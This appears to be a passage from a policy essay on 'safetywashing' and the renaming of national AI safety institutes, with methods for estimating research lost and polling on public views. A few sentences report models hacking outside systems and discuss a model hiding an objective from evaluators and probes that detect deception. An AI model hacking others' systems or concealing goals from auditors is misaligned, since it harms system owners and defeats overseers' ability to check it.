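Endicott may be right about the motive, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up. But Microsoft would also have to obey the law it was asking for. A company takes more risk by asking for binding rules than by signing a voluntary accord, though the risk is small until Congress seems likely to act.

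### Safetywashing

Companies can easily start or stop using the word "safety" without changing their research. Using it reassures customers and may head off regulation, while a company that wants government contracts may drop it. The word was a poor guide to the work at two organizations. OpenAI used "safety" most often when it disbanded its Superalignment team, and the British institute expanded its alignment work after "safety" was removed from its title.

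Decisions that delay a company's revenue are better evidence because they are harder to explain as publicity. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant "not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. On the day of the signing, however, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding while it delayed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI may have become more careful after the incidents, or it may act on some warnings and not others.

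A company can also do real work that it calls safety but that mainly makes its models more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on ordinary tests of ability, then measured how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A developer could improve its results on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models generally did worse.

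A model that gives fewer false answers to medical questions is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it knows more. But the developer would have made that improvement anyway, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a safety programme. NSF's 2023 call for safety research also excluded safety gains that were merely by-products of greater capability.

The accord's controls against hacking would probably pass this test, because a more capable model doesn't automatically stay out of other people's computers. Its promise to monitor alignment is harder to check. Seth and Sankarapu explain that a model that hides an objective while evaluators watch will produce the same record as a model with no hidden objective. They cite one study in which linear probes of a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but independent evaluators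 don't usually have the access this requires. The published accounts of the accord don't mention any required level of access for the external auditor. An auditor who can only question the model and read the company's documents could confirm that the controls exist, but could not rule out a hidden objective.

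## Estimating what a change of name costs

Anyone who wants to know what a renamed institute lost has to examine its projects, because how often an organisation uses the word "safety" is a poor measure of its research. With a good enough list of projects, an outsider can express the loss as a single number, but that number will depend on how much they value each research subject.

### Why counting the word misleads

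Counting uses of the word "safety" is easy, but the count falls whenever a team relabels its work, even if every experiment continues. DARPA's report on AI Forge would score zero, although it invites research on systems that pursue the wrong goal.

The edited medical grants at NIH suggest how large this error can be. Xie and colleagues took 150 grants whose summaries had lost every term that NIH later screened for. A word count would record all 150 as losses. Two reviewers compared the two versions of each summary without knowing which came first. They agreed that 70 had lost or redefined some research content and that 68 had not, and they disagreed about 12. Even 70 may be too many, because deleting a population's name could count as a change of content.

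Counting uses of the word "safety" can also hide cuts to safety research. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in the year it used the word most, so a count would have missed that cut. If an institute replaced all its work on loss of control with tests of whether chatbots get facts right, and called both "safety", the count would not change.

Comparing official descriptions is better but still risky. When Canada was setting up its AI Safety Institute, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, listed "ethical governance of synthetic content" (deepfakes and other AI-generated material) among the key research areas. The equivalent list in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) instead has "technical mitigation strategies" and safer system design. But the institute was leading international research on synthetic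 content with Australia, and published an agenda for it in July 2025. Someone comparing only the two lists would wrongly conclude that it had dropped the subject.

### Sorting projects without their labels

A better measure would classify each project by both its method and the harm it addresses, because the two can change separately. For example, if an interpretability team shifts from studying hidden goals to studying planted backdoors, its method stays the same but the harm it addresses changes from loss of control to misuse.

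The work would go roughly like this:

1. List every project from the year before the renaming, the year after, and a later year to catch drift.
2. Remove the institute's name, the date, and words such as "safety", "security" and "resilience" from the descriptions. Names of AI models have to go too, because a reviewer who sees "GPT-5.5" can guess the year.
3. Have two reviewers separately record each project's method and harm, splitting a project between harms where necessary.
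4. Add up the staff time or money spent on each harm, so that a two-week pilot doesn't count as much as a three-year programme.
5. Check a sample against published code, data and experiments, because applicants write descriptions to please funders.

The last step is the hardest. When Xie and colleagues asked reviewers whether 50 projects had met a category's definition in 2024, the reviewers agreed on every one. When they asked whether later public records still showed work on the same population, the reviewers agreed on 42. That sounds high, but most of the answers were the same, so two people answering at random in those proportions would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

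κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the raters agreed on 84% of the projects, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about 78% (κ = 0.26). Reviewers of AI projects would probably have the same trouble. They could easily agree on what a proposal promised and still disagree about whether the research took place.

### Four institutes that kept the word

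To separate the effect of renaming from changes across the whole field, a researcher would compare the renamed institutes with ones that kept "Safety" in their names. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia all have one.

Canada has the best-documented grants. The government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes a remit that covers impersonation, fraud and systems that may be dangerous or "hinder human oversight". The institute's grant programme is broader. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts it at C$27 million and lists bias and discrimination alongside disinformation, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs the programme.

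Canada therefore funds the subject that British ministers removed, and calls it "safety". One of its two largest projects from 2025 addresses dialect bias, in which AI serves speakers of some dialects worse than speakers of others.

The dialect project was probably a substantial part of the programme. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that small grants would typically be C$100,000 and large ones up to C$700,000. Ten small grants and two large ones at those amounts total exactly the C$2.4 million that Davidson reports for the year. At C$700,000, the dialect project would be about 29% of that total.

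The programme also shifted its focus while keeping its name. Its directors said in February 2025 that they would begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term threat to human survival. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a year later the programme was funding four projects in Britain's Alignment Project, at up to C$165,000 a year each. Institutes with "Safety" and "Security" in their names both moved towards alignment, so the name probably had little to do with the growth of British alignment research.

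However, the Canadian grants went through a fund that the British institute had designed. If Britain had abandoned alignment, Canada's spending on it might have fallen too, and a comparison of the two would not have shown the effect. Researchers call this spillover, and it is a serious problem when comparing institutes that share money and test models together.

*National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that the Canadian government pledged C$50 million to its institute in June 2026, the same amount as the launch funding. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the institute would conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models, a few days before news broke that American officials had told their centre to stop publishing. The Canadian institute also uses the initials CAISI, as the American centre did until autumn 2026, so anyone collecting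 these records could confuse the two.

Japan's institute opened in February 2024, so it has a year of work from before the British renaming to use for comparison. It had about 30 staff when a draft government plan called for "immediately" doubling the number, according to The Legal Wire. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported that the draft also named criminal misuse and misinformation as risks of AI. The Cabinet Office of Japan's draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), calls for a neutral public body to check AI's safety and reliability. The institute's Japanese name spells out the English word "safety" phonetically, so dropping the word would be at least as visible as it was in English.

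The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as examining evaluation methods, creating standards and building international agreement. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including defence, and one of the institute's three teams works on security. The institute sets its scope "flexibly", taking account of global trends, which include what Britain and the United States are doing. It could therefore follow those two countries without changing its name or its written remit.

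South Korea's institute is harder to rename, because its name is in a statute. The AI Basic Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) has an article headed "AI Safety Institute". The government opened the institute in November 2024, before parliament passed the Act, and the law gives it the job of analysing safety risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. It belongs to ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that it started with eight staff and planned to have about 30. Kim said it was not a regulator and would try to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles for companies, an aim that would also fit the remit of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

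Australia decided to create an AI Safety Institute well after Britain and the United States had dropped the word, committing A$29.9 million, according to Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025). *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by Ayres and Charlton, the ministers responsible, gives its purpose as evaluating new capabilities, sharing information and supporting action on risks. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, says the institute will also advise regulators and help shape international governance. It has begun studying the risks of many AI agents interacting, according to the centre. Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, called human control the defining question of AI safety. The institute began operating on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*, so there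 is no earlier work to compare.

The four institutes are also much smaller than Britain's. Canada's launch funding averaged C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's £66 million at recent exchange rates. Governments that kept the word "safety" may also have been more supportive of safety research from the start, in which case a gap between Canada and the United States would reflect that support as well as the choice of name.

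A small comparison institute can also make the estimate very unstable. Suppose a renamed institute has 20 researchers on loss of control before the change and 30 afterwards, while a comparison institute goes from four to eight. If the renamed institute had also doubled, it would have 40, so the estimate is that it kept 30/40, or 75%, of the work it would otherwise have done. If the comparison institute had hired two fewer people, the estimate would have been 100%. These numbers are invented, but an institute with 30 employees could easily have only four working on one subject.

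### Putting a number on the loss

Let *f* be the fraction of work on a subject that survives the renaming, measured against what the institute would otherwise have done. Let *w* be the share of the institute's total value that someone assigns to that subject, with the weights adding up to one. The retained share *R* is the sum over all subjects:

*R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

All the inputs in the examples that follow are illustrative. Suppose someone gives misuse a weight of 40%, loss of control 35% and social harms 25%, and the renamed institute keeps everything except its work on social harms. Then

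*R* = 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75,

and the renaming has cost a quarter of the institute's value. For someone who cares only about misuse and loss of control, the same renaming costs nothing. Their weights are about 53% and 47%, both subjects survive in full, and *R* is 1.

Much of the disagreement over whether a renaming is harmless or disastrous may come from these weights. Better measurement could establish what happened to *f*, but not how much research on bias is worth. The amount spent doesn't determine the weights either, because a cheap project on a neglected harm may be worth more than an expensive one on a subject that companies already study.

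The estimated loss also depends on the starting point. The renaming removed a whole subject, bias, from the British institute's founding plans, but the institute's published projects may have included very little work on it. The formula also leaves out any benefit from moving the freed staff to other subjects, which would make the loss smaller for people who value those subjects.

### Renaming or refusing

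Research institutes sometimes change their names hoping to avoid closure. Let *p* be the chance that an institute closes if it keeps its old name, and *q* the chance that it closes if it changes it. Assume that any closure happens at the start, so that a closed institute produces nothing, and that an institute that keeps its name and survives also keeps all its work.

The expected value of refusing is then 1 − *p*, and the expected value of renaming is (1 − *q*)*R*. Renaming is better when

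(1 − *q*)*R* > 1 − *p*.

With *R* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.05, the left side is 0.7125, so renaming is worth it only if the chance of closure under the old name exceeds about 29%.

Drift raises that figure. Suppose the retained work shrinks by 10% a year after the first year. Over five years the institute keeps an average of about 82% of it (100%, 90%, 81%, 72.9% and 65.6%). Multiplying 0.7125 by that average gives 0.584, so *p* must exceed about 42%.

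The table repeats both calculations for people who give social harms different weights, still assuming that all work on those harms ends and that *q* is 5%.

| Weight on social harms | Retained share at first | Closure risk that justifies renaming, no drift | Same, with 10% annual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Above 5% | Above 22% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Above 29% | Above 42% |
| 60% | 0.40 | Above 62% | Above 69% |

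Drift matters most to the person in the first row, who might otherwise accept a new name with little thought. With a fairly slow loss of 10% a year, the risk of closure needed to justify the change more than quadruples.

The timing of closure also matters. If the institute would close halfway through the five years, it gets at least two and a half years of full work by refusing. Without drift, and with a weight of 25% on social harms, the threshold then rises from 29% to about 54%. A director who expects the institute to stay open until the next election has good reason to refuse.

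The weakest assumption is that refusing to rename saves all the work. British ministers could have dropped work on bias without changing the institute's name. If that work would be lost either way, its loss doesn't count against renaming, and, leaving drift aside, renaming is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of closure at all.

But renaming may not lower the risk. The American centre changed its name and still lost two directors and its freedom to publish. If *q* were 20% instead of 5%, the threshold in the main example would rise from 29% to 40%. If *q* were as high as *p*, there would be no reason to rename.

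*p* is hard to estimate. In Britain it was probably close to zero, because the government was building the institute up. In the United States in February 2025, when officials were preparing to fire most of the staff, 29% doesn't seem too high. In both countries, though, ministers or officials made the decision, and the scientists could only stay or leave. The calculation is more useful to people who choose their own words, such as a professor writing a grant application, for whom *p* is the chance of rejection.

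### The dispute over changing words deliberately

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, came close to recommending a trade of this kind on the day of the British renaming. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it said that American policymakers might copy the new name and "That's fine", since the name wasn't worth debating. But it wanted the American institute to keep working on both misuse and technical faults in AI systems. The group left the value of work on bias open to debate, so it probably gave social harms little weight. For an organisation with those values, *R* stays close to 1 as long as the technical work survives.

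Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, used the government's vocabulary to defend research that safety researchers already wanted. In the group's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke argued that the inability to explain a model's output is "a serious national security risk" and praised the plan's call for work on interpretability, control and robustness. That call later became AI Forge. Nonnecke still used the word "safety" in the article. Advocates can add the new words and keep the old one, which loses much less than replacing it if officials will tolerate both.

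Critics reply that accepting the new word concedes the argument. In an opinion article dated 3 July about the American renaming, Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote that "language is never neutral" and that the change marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. He was right about the change in priorities, but defending the word "safety" might not have saved the old duties.

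*AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, whose author used to work in national security, warns that if discussion of AI security comes to focus on leading laboratories and geopolitics, the ordinary weaknesses that affect millions of organisations may get too little attention. It also warns that this framing could justify "extraordinary interventions" by governments. If a researcher calls a project national security to protect it, officials may later take the phrase literally and classify the results, as they did with American cyber testing.

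Another objection is that swapping the words confuses people. In *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company complains that blurring safety and security leads to "misplaced regulatory requirements". Lin and colleagues also want a clear boundary between the two. The Center for AI Policy showed this confusion when it wrote that the British institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the aeroplane. Like Meyer in Fortune, the Center missed the institute's continuing work on loss of control, and the word "security" made that mistake easy.

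Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) quotes experts who disagreed about how much the British renaming mattered. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne said that some safety work, such as preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, appeared to be continuing in Britain. Chris Sestito, head of the security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship and forget that it includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. His worry could be a reason to defend the word's full meaning, but also a reason for a researcher working on that problem to choose a different word.

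The objection about future money has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from medicine. Advocates and researchers use NIH's spending categories to argue that a disease deserves more funding, and they can't easily point to a project that is still funded but no longer counted in its category. The missing words also tend to stay missing. Xie and colleagues checked 200 projects whose summaries had lost a population's name in 2025, and only three named the population again by the end of September 2026. A researcher who drops "safety" until politics changes may end up leaving it out for longer by copying text from the last application into the next.

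Renaming partly harms other people, and a calculation for a single institute leaves that harm out. Each body that drops the word "safety" makes it a little harder for the rest to show that a field called AI safety exists and needs money. If the loss to other researchers equals 10% of the institute's original value, the threshold without drift rises from 29% to about 39%. The 10% is a guess, and a body worried about its own survival has little reason to count losses to others.

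### What the public makes of the two words

No published experiment appears to have tested "security" against "safety" while keeping everything else the same. Some advocates may hope that voters find "security" more persuasive, while critics fear that it will confuse them.

The closest polls pair "safety" with "security". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between policies for advanced AI, and mandatory "safety and security standards" beat every alternative. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall for Gallup, found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. Both polls suggest that "safety" doesn't put most Americans off, at least beside "security", but they can't show which word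 people were responding to.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of AI risk messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The test compared themes rather than names, but it suggests that the harm an institute talks about may matter more to the public than whether its name includes "Safety" or "Security". The result is also awkward for the renamed institutes, because "security" does not first bring to mind jobs or children.

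An older survey, reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, varied a single term. People gave similar answers about whether the technology needs careful management when the question referred to AI, robots or both. But neither term had been through a political fight like the one over "safety", so the result is weak evidence about the newer dispute.

The missing experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show everyone the same description of an institute's work, randomly naming the institute the AI Safety Institute for half of them and the AI Security Institute for the rest, and ask whether it deserves more public money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the 5% significance level, with support near 50%, they would need about 1,570 people in each group. A poll of the AI Policy Institute's size, split in two, could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points. Before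 showing the description, the researchers should also give people the name alone and ask what they think the institute does. If the "Security" group rarely mentions biased decisions or systems that escape human control, the critics would have their first direct evidence that the new name misleads the public.
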